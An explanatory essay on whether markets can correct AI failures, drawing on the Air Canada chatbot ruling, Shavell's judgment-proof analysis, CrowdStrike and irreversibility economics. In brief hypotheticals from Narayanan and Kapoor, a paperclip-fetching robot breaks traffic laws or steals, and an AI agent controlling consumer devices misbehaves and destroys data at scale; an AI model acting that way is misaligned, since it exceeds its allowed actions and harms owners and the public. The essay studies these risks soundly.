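# Bounded damage per incident and whether markets can learn from AI failures

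## How does a market learn from a product that fails?

Market correction is the process in which a failed product costs its seller money, buyers leave, and sellers change what they sell, all without a central plan. If a brand of kettle leaks, people return it, buy another brand and warn their friends, and the maker either fixes the design or loses sales to a firm with a better kettle. Many people expect the same process to improve artificial intelligence (AI) as companies sell more of it, because badly behaved systems will lose money and better ones will replace them. For this to happen, the people who have to pay, switch and redesign must still be able to do so after each failure, which is easily true of a leaking kettle but may not be true of some uses of AI.

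### From failure to repair

A market can learn from a failure only after someone notices it. Tests before sale find many faults but not all. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example. Epic, a maker of medical-records software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it relied partly on judgements that doctors had already made.

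Customers notice faults too, and they complain more when they cannot easily leave. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) found that tweets to major US airlines rose when flights ran late, especially in markets where the late airline operated a large share of the flights.

Next, somebody has to trace the harm to a product. This is fairly easy in transport, where a crash involves an identifiable vehicle and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media. Critics blame recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute what the algorithms cause, and the companies have arguably felt little commercial pressure to change them.

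The seller then has to bear the cost, through refunds, damages, fines or lost sales. If a fault harms N buyers by an amount L each, and the seller bears a share q of that harm, the fault costs the seller q × N × L. A seller who cares only about money will fix the fault when the repair costs less than that. When q is close to one, the seller has about as much reason to fix the fault as the buyers have to want it fixed, but when q is close to zero, the seller can leave it in place indefinitely, however much harm it does.

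Buyers also respond by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and distinguished it from "voice", or complaint. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he accepted that falling revenue and the threat of going out of business can push managers to improve a firm's performance, but he doubted that competition always has this effect. Lowenstein (2025) traces the book to an observation about Nigeria's railways. Their poor service provoked no demand for reform because the most dissatisfied freight customers had moved to private truckers and were no longer pressing for improvement.

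Hirschman also saw that exit can be too fast. According to the Flossbach von Storch Research Institute's (2023) summary of his argument, the mechanism needs both alert customers, whose departure signals the defect, and inert customers, who stay and give the seller time to catch up. If every customer left on the first day, the firm would learn of the defect but have no income to fix it.

The last step in learning from a failure is redesign, which may be done by the seller, a competitor, or the authorities that set the rules for a whole trade. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices to which automated trading probably contributed, new curbs included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

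### One small case: Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the same site, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within days, but Air Canada refused.

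This was an incident: one event, or one chain of events with a single cause, in which an AI system does harm or nearly does. Its severity, the amount of harm one incident does in a stated unit, was a few hundred Canadian dollars. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, found that Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48. It ordered the airline to pay the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees: C$812.02 in all. (The tribunal's own fare figures contain two adding slips of ten dollars each, both in the airline's favour.)

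Air Canada (2024) reported operating revenue of C$21.833 billion for 2023, or about C$692 a second, so the award cost it a little over one second of revenue. The bad publicity probably cost more, but nobody has put a figure on it.

The feedback loop was slow. Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, an employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt declined. The order to pay came a year after that admission and fifteen months after the bad advice.

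The airline argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. If the argument had become the general rule, q would have fallen to zero for every false statement a company's chatbot makes, and damage to its reputation would have been almost the company's only concern. Even under Rivers's ruling, q can be small. If a hundred passengers had followed the same advice and only Moffatt had pressed a claim, they would have lost about C$65,000 in total, and the airline would have borne roughly one per cent of it.

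What changed afterwards is less clear. Within days of the ruling, Ashley Belanger of Ars Technica found no chatbot support on the airline's site, but the airline did not answer when she asked whether it had withdrawn the tool (*Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline’s chatbot*). Neither her article nor the Canadian Press article on CTV News, *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, reported any loss of passengers. A large loss would have been surprising, since few people choose an airline for its chatbot. If the airline did fix the problem, it did so because of embarrassment and a small bill.

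Other firms learned of the case too. The ruling binds no other court, but news of it spread widely, and lawyers used it to advise clients. In *A Word of Caution*, the law firm McMillan told clients to keep chatbots simple, test them carefully before launch and publish disclaimers. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gave similar warnings, as did Business Law Today.

Some of this advice, such as testing the chatbot, improves the product, but adding a disclaimer only shifts the risk to the customer. Brent Arnold, a lawyer interviewed by the Canadian Press, thought that a warning strong enough to protect the company would leave customers little reason to use the tool. McMillan also urged companies in such disputes to consider settling out of court, because a claim for C$812.02 had made international news. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every company took it, fewer failures would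 become public and the rest of the market would have less to learn from.

The case is an imperfect example of AI failure because it is unclear what kind of AI, if any, the chatbot used. An Air Canada spokesperson said that the company developed it before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked. Yet in 2023 the airline's chief information officer described it as an AI "experiment" that at first cost much more than paying staff to answer simple queries. Moffatt's case is good evidence of how a company, its customers and its lawyers respond to an automated error, but weak evidence of how often newer systems make one.

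### Why profit might favour well-behaved AI

Optimists generalise from cases like this. They argue that customers pay for AI because it does something they want, so lying to passengers or ignoring instructions is a product defect like any other. Firms that sell defective AI pay refunds and lose contracts, while firms that sell reliable AI grow, so over time commercial success selects for good behaviour. Sellers need not be wise or well-meaning. Even if a careless seller never learns, the average product improves as its customers move to a careful one.

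Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They add that organisations hand over responsibility gradually, so a system has to perform reliably on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything bigger to do. Similar reasoning appears in the argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and using what goes wrong at each step to make the next one safer.

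Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise, which General Motors owned, expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results and was closing down as they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference in fortunes. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only a handful of firms, and Tesla, which they also call aggressive, had not yet clearly suffered for it. Regulators also contributed to the difference, as Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence. They accept this, and want regulation to fill the gaps that market forces leave.

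AI companies make a version of the argument about themselves. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI developer Anthropic, said at an event in December 2025 that nobody asks for a less safe product, and drew a comparison with crash tests for cars, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* gives her view some outside support, crediting the company's emphasis on safety with helping it win over large businesses. Customers' preference for careful suppliers helps the optimists' case, but we can't infer from it what happens after a failure that the supplier or its customers cannot absorb.

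### The condition: everyone survives the failure

Each step of the learning loop in Moffatt depended on someone who could still act after the failure. The passenger was able to spend fifteen months pursuing a refund. The airline could pay it from a second's revenue and still had staff to change its website. The tribunal was open, and other companies were still in business to read about the ruling.

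Ruin is a loss that leaves a person or company unable to try again, such as death or liquidation. Damage is bounded when the harm from any one incident is limited enough that those who must pay, switch and redesign can carry on. The optimists' argument depends on bounded damage. A low average loss is not enough, because a single incident above the limit can remove the people who were supposed to learn from it.

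A record of small losses is also weak evidence that a ceiling exists, because some kinds of loss have a heavy tail, which means that a few very large events make up much of the total. For example, two products might each fail a thousand times. Every failure of the first costs C$800. The second product's failures also cost C$800 each, except for one that does C$800 million of damage and accounts for 99.9 per cent of the product's total harm. If that failure is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, someone who has watched the second product's first 500 failures has an even chance of having seen only C$800 losses, and so of being unable to tell the two products apart.

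Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a company deploying AI might be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, since "it might take down civilization with it". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not rely on the market alone either. In June 2026 he argued that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His position is compatible with his sister Daniela's, since customers can punish an unreliable product and a government can stop one whose first serious failure would come too late for customers to punish.

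### Bounded for whom?

A bound always belongs to somebody. The same incident can be a minor expense for one party and ruin for another.

The limit on a victim's loss depends on what was at stake. Moffatt lost a few hundred dollars and recovered them. According to the Canadian Press, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, has warned that a bank's chatbot can do far more harm to someone whose "financial life is at risk". When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the victim's loss has no limit. The market may still learn from the death, because relatives can sue, passengers can switch and engineers can rewrite the software, but none of this can reverse the victim's loss.

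Cruise did not last long enough to benefit from its mistakes, but the self-driving industry continued, with Waymo ahead. This fits the economists' neat models in which, as Lowenstein puts it, another firm replaces a bankrupt one. A market can survive a firm's failure if rivals remain and can find out what went wrong. Victims may still go uncompensated, and a firm that could never pay in full for its worst accident has less reason to prevent it.

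Losses that are bounded for each customer can add up to enough to ruin their insurer. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand companies that all license the same chatbot, and one faulty update costs each of them C$1 million. Any one of those companies might absorb its loss, but the insurer would face C$1 billion in claims at once. The chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders together is called accumulation risk.

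The economists' replacement firm has no counterpart at the level of society. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines, which controls almost every consumer device, misbehaves and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Buyers could hardly switch to a rival if nearly all of them depended on the same agent, and many of the businesses that might build a better one would have lost their own records. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself. They propose spreading AI among many deployers so that no single failure reaches everyone.

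## What happens when one loss is larger than the firm can pay?

A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm it has done, but victims cannot collect more than the firm owns. A firm that owns $100 million and does $1 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, even if every victim sues and wins. The seller's share of the harm, q, therefore shrinks as the harm grows beyond the seller's assets.

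Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that a liability larger than a firm's assets has the same effect on its decisions as a liability equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same financial reason to avoid an accident that costs $100,000 as one that costs $30,000.

### A worthwhile precaution that the firm skips

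Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets sells a product that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The firm could halve that chance by spending $2 million a year. These figures are invented to illustrate Shavell's reasoning.

| | Expected loss a year without the precaution | Expected loss a year with it | Saving | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10m | $5m | $5m | $2m |
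| The firm | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | $2m |

Each expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost. The precaution would give society a net gain of $3 million a year, but the firm would lose $1.5 million a year by buying it, so a firm that cares only about money skips it. The firm would need assets of about $400 million before the precaution paid for itself. Shavell proved more generally that a firm takes no care below a certain level of assets, and that above that level its care rises with its assets.

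The same gap affects whether the firm sells the product at all. With the precaution, the product costs society $7 million a year: $5 million in expected harm plus $2 million for the precaution. Without the precaution, the firm expects to lose only $1 million, so it will sell a product that earns $3 million a year. Shavell's example was an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility can lose only its own $100 million.

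A small effect works in the opposite direction. If a firm goes bankrupt, its victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on safety, so the firm buys safety at a slight discount. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits the economist T. Randolph Beard with this point and notes Shavell's answer that the discount matters less as accidents become rarer. In the example, the discount is worth $10,000 a year, against a shortfall of $1.5 million.

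The legal rule matters more. The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Buying the precaution would then free the firm from liability, which is worth $1 million a year instead of $0.5 million. Our firm would still skip the precaution, but any firm with more than $200 million would buy it, so the problem is milder under negligence, as Shavell found. However, negligence is harder for courts to apply. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a court must determine both how much care would have been best and how much the firm took. For a new kind of AI product, there may be no settled standard of care. A firm that meets the standard also pays nothing towards the remaining harm, so it has too little reason to limit its sales.

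Insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive, because an insurer that priced the risk accurately would charge the firm for the whole expected loss. But the firm has little reason to buy such a policy, since nine tenths of the premium on $1 billion of cover would go toward losses beyond what the firm could pay.

Evidence from the oil industry suggests that firms do behave this way. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, at premiums that reflected their risk, as the American Economic Association explains. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the requirement substantially improved small firms' environmental outcomes and reduced their production. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The small drillers had evidently been leaving some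 of their costs to other people. Insurers could price this risk partly from each driller's safety record, but most AI companies have no comparable record of large accidents.

### When nobody sues

Even a rich firm bears little of the cost if its victims never bring a claim. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argued that the choice between letting victims sue afterwards and setting safety rules in advance depends on whether the authorities or the firms know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would face a suit at all, and how much each system costs to run. He thought that liability suited typical accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment called for safety rules.

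The effects of the second and third conditions multiply. If our $100 million firm expects its victims to sue successfully only one time in five, its saving from the precaution falls from $0.5 million to $0.1 million. Victims may fail to sue because the harm is spread thinly among them, takes years to appear, or can't be traced to a particular product.

Start-ups that sell automated legal help may be both hard to sue and unable to pay for the harm they cause, according to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026). A small company can serve thousands of users at low cost, and a systematic error could harm so many of them that the company's assets would cover only a fraction of the damage. Its terms of service often limit its liability. The users, many of whom turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, would need money for a lawsuit and proof that the software was at fault.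 A market of such companies could grow for years while the companies learned little from the harm they did.

Safety rules are also imperfect, because regulators may know less about a risk than the firms they regulate. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone produces the right amount of care, and using both is generally better.

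### Surviving fifty releases

So far, the firm's collapse has counted as a single cost. But a firm that sells one release after another also loses the chance to make later releases and correct its mistakes when it collapses.

Suppose every release carries a 1 per cent chance of a failure that closes the firm. The chance of surviving fifty releases is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 per cent, so roughly four firms in ten would have closed by then. Only 37 per cent would survive a hundred releases, and less than 1 per cent would survive five hundred. If the risk never falls, every firm that keeps releasing will eventually have a failure that closes it.

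An average over many firms hides the ones that fail. Suppose 1,000 firms are worth $100 million each, and each release has a 99 per cent chance of raising a firm's value by 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of reducing it to zero permanently. The average value rises by almost 4 per cent with each release and reaches about $694 million after fifty. By then, about 605 firms are worth $1.15 billion each, and the other 395 no longer exist. Anyone who surveyed only the survivors would find growth after every release and no disasters.

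The average is the right figure for an investor who owns a slice of every firm, but not for the people who run one firm or for customers who have built their business around one supplier. For society, the average is a fair guide if a collapse hurts only the owners. But if each failure also does $1 billion of harm to other people, most of that harm never appears in the value of any firm.

Having many sellers helps. If fifty firms each make one release with a 1% chance of terminal failure, we should expect 0.5 terminal failures, and at least some firms will survive to learn from any that occur. This assumes that failures are independent and that each one affects only the firm that caused it. A flaw in a component that all fifty firms use would violate both assumptions.

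The risk could also fall over time. If the first release carried a 1 per cent risk and each later one were a tenth less risky than the one before, the chance of surviving all fifty would rise to roughly 90 per cent. The firm would have to learn about terminal failures from ordinary ones, because it would not survive a terminal failure to apply the lesson.

### What a clean record can show

A record of small losses is weak evidence that no large one is coming. If a product fails with probability p on each use, and one use does not affect another, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent. At any higher rate, a failure-free record this long would occur less than one time in twenty. For large n the limit is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural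 logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. A buyer with that record has good reason to think the product fails less than once in 300 uses, but no statistical grounds for thinking it fails less than once in 1,000. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a product used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

A successful chatbot could reach three million clean uses in days, which is enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. So the market's experience is good evidence about faults that can occur in any single conversation. It is much weaker evidence about faults that arise once per release, such as a bad update that reaches every customer together, because each release then counts as only one trial. Fifty clean releases are consistent with a risk of nearly 6 per cent per release. Ruling out a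 1 per cent risk would take about 300 clean releases, and a firm whose true risk was 1 per cent would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. A major change to the product also makes the old record less relevant.

Suppose the firm that skips the $2 million precaution competes with a firm that sells the same product and pays for the precaution. Over ten years, the careful firm has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a large loss and the careless firm has a 90 per cent chance. Customers will probably see two equally reliable services, and the careless firm can charge less because it spends $2 million a year less. They will move to the careless firm, and the market will reward it until the large loss happens. Hirschman's alert customers cannot help, because they have no defect to notice.

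Trout makes a similar argument about frontier AI (the most capable systems). He accepts that customers reward firms for reducing frequent errors such as hallucinations (false claims presented as fact), but he sees no such reward for preventing a rare catastrophe. The incentive is even weaker when the victims are not customers, as with pollution, because the buyers are unharmed and have no selfish reason to leave.

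His evidence that AI companies neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive at best. It consists mainly of press reports of rushed safety tests, the closure of OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which about 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measured researchers' preferences rather than company spending.

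### How much do large firms have to lose?

Many AI companies are far richer than the firm in the example. Trout asked which of them could pay a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to place because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. He had expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem and was surprised to find that it was not. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.)

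The two uncertain cases have grown a great deal since then. Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than thirty times the figure Trout used (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). For losses up to $20 billion, the deep-pockets reply is therefore stronger now than when he made it.

A company's wealth is much less reassuring when losses are larger, because the size of the harm matters relative to the size of the firm. If every sum of money in the first example is multiplied by 5,000, a company with $500 billion in assets skips a $10 billion precaution against a 1 per cent chance of $5 trillion in harm. Part of a company's wealth may also vanish when it is needed. Trout notes that a start-up's assets are mostly software, reputation and staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that investors might rush to sell their shares after a disaster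 instead of putting in more money. The companies that use AI don't have to be rich, either. Shavell observed in 1986 that American states typically let people form a corporation without any minimum capital.

Firms also want to survive, because bankruptcy would cost the owners their future profits as well as their present assets, a point Trout takes from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. Suppose our firm has $100 million in assets and expects future profits worth another $400 million. It now has $500 million at stake, so the precaution saves it $2.5 million a year and is worth buying. For a listed company, the share price gives managers a running estimate of that stake. Concern for future profits probably explains much of the care profitable companies take.

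But the same motive can work against safety when a company is short of money. If spending $2 million on the precaution raised the firm's chance of running out of cash by one percentage point, the owners would lose $5 million in expectation to save $2.5 million. Evans and Gilpatric found that when poor profits are the main threat, firms take even less care than their limited assets alone would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in this position because they fear falling behind competitors more than a rare accident. Studies he cites found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins, though other causes could explain this.

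Share prices and reputations also depend on what investors and customers can see. Both groups see the same clean record, so the rule of three puts the same limit on what each can infer from it. Neither will penalize a company for skipping a precaution they have never heard of, and a fall in the share price after the accident comes too late to change what that firm did. Expecting a fall can make managers more careful beforehand, but only if they think the accident is likely enough to plan for.

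### Bankruptcy as a warning to rivals

A bankruptcy is hard to ignore. When a product bankrupts its maker, competitors may redesign their own products, and their investors and customers will probably ask whether they have.

The warning works when rivals have enough to lose but have underestimated the danger. Suppose a competitor has $500 million at stake and believes its annual risk of disaster is 0.2 per cent. Halving that risk would cut its expected losses by $0.5 million a year, so it does not buy the $2 million precaution. After the first firm collapses, the competitor raises its estimate to 1 per cent. Halving the risk would now cut its expected losses by $2.5 million a year, so it buys the precaution.

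A competitor with only $100 million at stake would make no such change. Even after it accepts that the risk is 1 per cent, the precaution saves it $0.5 million a year, as in the first example, because it still would not pay for most of the harm. If small firms make up most of the market, a series of bankruptcies could therefore leave the practice in place. A government rescue would weaken the warning further, because rivals would see that a firm can cause a disaster and survive.

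Rivals also need to find out what went wrong, but they may have an interest in keeping quiet, because buyers often judge a whole industry by its worst member. Trout gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which damaged the reputation of every nuclear operator in the country. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about the owner's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. After other nuclear plant owners pressed them to settle, the two sides did so abruptly. But the accident also led operators to set up a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout considers it unusually effective self-regulation, though he says it relied on the threat of further government regulation.

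## Is it size or irreversibility that stops learning?

When a failure bankrupts a firm, the loss is both large and permanent, so we cannot tell from bankruptcy alone which of the two ended the firm's chance to learn. But losses often have only one of these properties. A computer outage can cost billions of dollars and be over within weeks, while a fatal accident may barely affect a company's accounts. Harm is irreversible when nobody can feasibly undo it or compensate for it. Irreversibility, like a bound, applies to a particular party. For example, a bankruptcy is irreversible for the firm but not for its market.

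### Four failures

The harm from Air Canada's bad refund advice was small and reversible. The airline repaid Moffatt, and any company with a chatbot could act differently afterward.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was far larger and still mostly reversible. CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company whose Falcon software watches for attacks on customers' computers, sent out a faulty update that made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Their owners included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), so the disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests.

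In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the test rules, and the first rules sent to customers, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read it. A rule released in July did require a value there, and computers crashed when the software tried to read data that did not exist. Several earlier deployments could not have triggered the fault, so their success was no evidence that it was absent.

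*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives the best-known loss estimate. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, issued it five days after the outage. It covers direct losses at the 500 largest US companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them and cost each about $43 million on average. The six airlines affected lost roughly $860 million, less than half a per cent of their revenue. Delta Air Lines alone later put its loss at about $500 million, so the airline figure may be too low.

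Parametrix expected insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the total. CIO Dive reported a separate estimate by the analytics firm CyberCube of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, potentially the worst in twenty years of cyber insurance. Customers bore most of the losses themselves, but companies of this size could generally afford them.

The computers were also intact. About 97 per cent of the affected devices were working again by 24 July, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, although some companies needed weeks to recover. On 29 July, CrowdStrike counted about 99 per cent as many Windows machines online as before the update, a difference within its normal weekly variation.

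Everyone involved could still learn. CrowdStrike added the missing check, began releasing new rules to small groups of machines before wider ones, and let customers choose when and where to install them. Reuters reports that the company's share price fell 32 per cent in 11 days, erasing $25 billion of market value. Few customers left, however. In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) reported gross retention of 97 per cent, a measure of how much subscription revenue a company keeps from existing customers. Many who stayed seem to have bargained. Latka, a business-data site that draws on the company's annual report, describes discounts, free software modules and longer subscriptions. By July 2026, recurring revenue had grown 25 per cent in a year to $5.84 billion, according to CrowdStrike.

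Other firms learned less reliably. In November 2025 a small change to a configuration file spread across the network of Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, and caused its worst outage in six years. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* notes the resemblance to the CrowdStrike outage. Cloudflare is a capable firm and could have studied that earlier outage, but it did not fully apply the lesson.

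A single death is irreversible but small in scale. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Uber still suspended its road tests and changed its procedures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Every rival could read that finding and check its own cars, and the industry learned from her death.

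The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) covers losses that are both large and irreversible. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or to cut its potential permanently and drastically. He argued that trial and error cannot work here because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People developed their habits for handling danger through disasters that recur, such as epidemics, wars and industrial accidents, so they have no practice with a disaster that can happen only once.

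A loss can be final for one country but not for everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of France in 1940 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. France had fortified most of its borders but expected the Ardennes forest to slow an invader. Germany came through the forest quickly and France fell. Any lesson came too late for France's own defence, but its allies could still use it.

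### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher considered irreversible projects with uncertain costs, such as building on wild land. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such projects to some extent. Claude Henry reached a related result in the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* explains that a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. The participants in that experiment behaved as Henry predicted.

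An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. A company is considering a technology that it could use for two periods. There is an 80 per cent chance that the technology is good and brings a gain of 10 a period, and a 20 per cent chance that it is bad and causes a loss of 30 a period. The company bears the whole gain or loss, and a later gain counts as much as an earlier one. One period of full use is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average.

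Suppose the company releases the technology fully, sees how it performs, and can withdraw it after one period. The first period is worth 2. In the second, the company continues only if the technology is good, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the total is 10. If the company cannot withdraw the technology, the second period is also worth 2, and the total is 4.

The company could also wait. If the truth emerges anyway during the first period, perhaps because another country tries the technology, the company gains nothing at first and then 8 on average. Waiting is worse than a reversible release but twice as good as an irreversible one. The possible loss per period is the same whether or not the release is reversible, so the right decision changes only because of the ability to withdraw.

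A manager who checked only whether the irreversible release had a positive expected value would find that it was worth 4 and go ahead. This would be a mistake because it ignores the information that waiting would bring. If the company waited but learned nothing, it would have to release blindly in the second period, which is worth 2. With the information, waiting is worth 8. Economists call the difference of 6 the quasi-option value. Waiting also costs the company the 2 it could have expected from the first period. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* gives the general rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here 2 is less than 6, so the company should wait.

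As a third possibility, suppose the company pilots the technology at one-tenth scale and cannot withdraw even that much. The first period is worth 0.2. If the technology is good, the company expands to full scale in the second period. If it is bad, the company does not expand, but the pilot loses another 3. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.6.

| Choice | Value if the truth emerges anyway | Value if only use reveals the truth |
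|---|---|---|
| Full release, reversible | 10 | 10 |
| Full release, irreversible | 4 | 4 |
| Wait one period | 8 | 2 |
| Irreversible pilot at one-tenth scale | 7.6 | 7.6 |

In the right-hand column, the company learns nothing by waiting, so it later faces the same odds with one less period to benefit. Among the irreversible choices, the pilot is the best. In *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, Pindyck (1992) studied projects of this kind, where the builders find out how much time and material the work needs only by doing it.

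A smaller pilot is better as long as it still reveals whether the technology is good or bad. At a fraction s of full scale, its value is 8 − 4s. But a smaller pilot is also more likely to miss a harm. If a harm strikes one user in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that it affects no one in a pilot with 1,000 users. Suppose a pilot at one-tenth scale reveals whether the technology is good or bad with probability r, and the company expands anyway if it doesn't. The pilot is then worth 2.2 + 5.4r, so it beats an immediate irreversible release only if r is above one third.

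*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another. In our example a unit of gain is worth the same in either period, so this exception doesn't apply.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge treated the same difficulty as a practical problem for governments. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of the economy and is slow and expensive to change. Because forecasts were so poor, he recommended decisions whose mistakes people could discover and correct quickly and cheaply. He also wanted systems that stay controllable, choices that leave other options open, and plans whose results are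 tolerable even if their assumptions are wrong. Most of these criteria concern how soon people notice an error and how easily they can change course, and only one concerns the cost of the error itself.

### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended the reasoning from one decision to a whole economy, with generative AI as their main example. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, in which case it suffers the damage permanently. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

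A sector should adopt the new technology when

*gain from using it now > chance of disaster now × chance of being unable to switch back × lifetime loss from being stuck.*

If every sector could always switch back, the second term on the right would be zero, making the whole right-hand side zero. Each sector should then adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive than the old one, however large the potential damage. The size of the damage affects the decision only when multiplied by the chance that a sector cannot switch back.

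People in the model grow more confident as time passes without a disaster. Suppose they start by putting the chance that a disaster is coming at 20 per cent, and think that if one is coming, it would arrive at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten quiet years they should put the chance at about 8 per cent, and after twenty years at about 3 per cent. The best policy is to begin with the sectors where damage would be smallest and expand, slowly at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely.

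Faster technical progress can make it best to adopt a technology more slowly. When potential damages are large, society has more to lose from a more capable technology, and it gives up little by waiting briefly for a much richer future. Private firms adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage, which is the problem of a low q again. If regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

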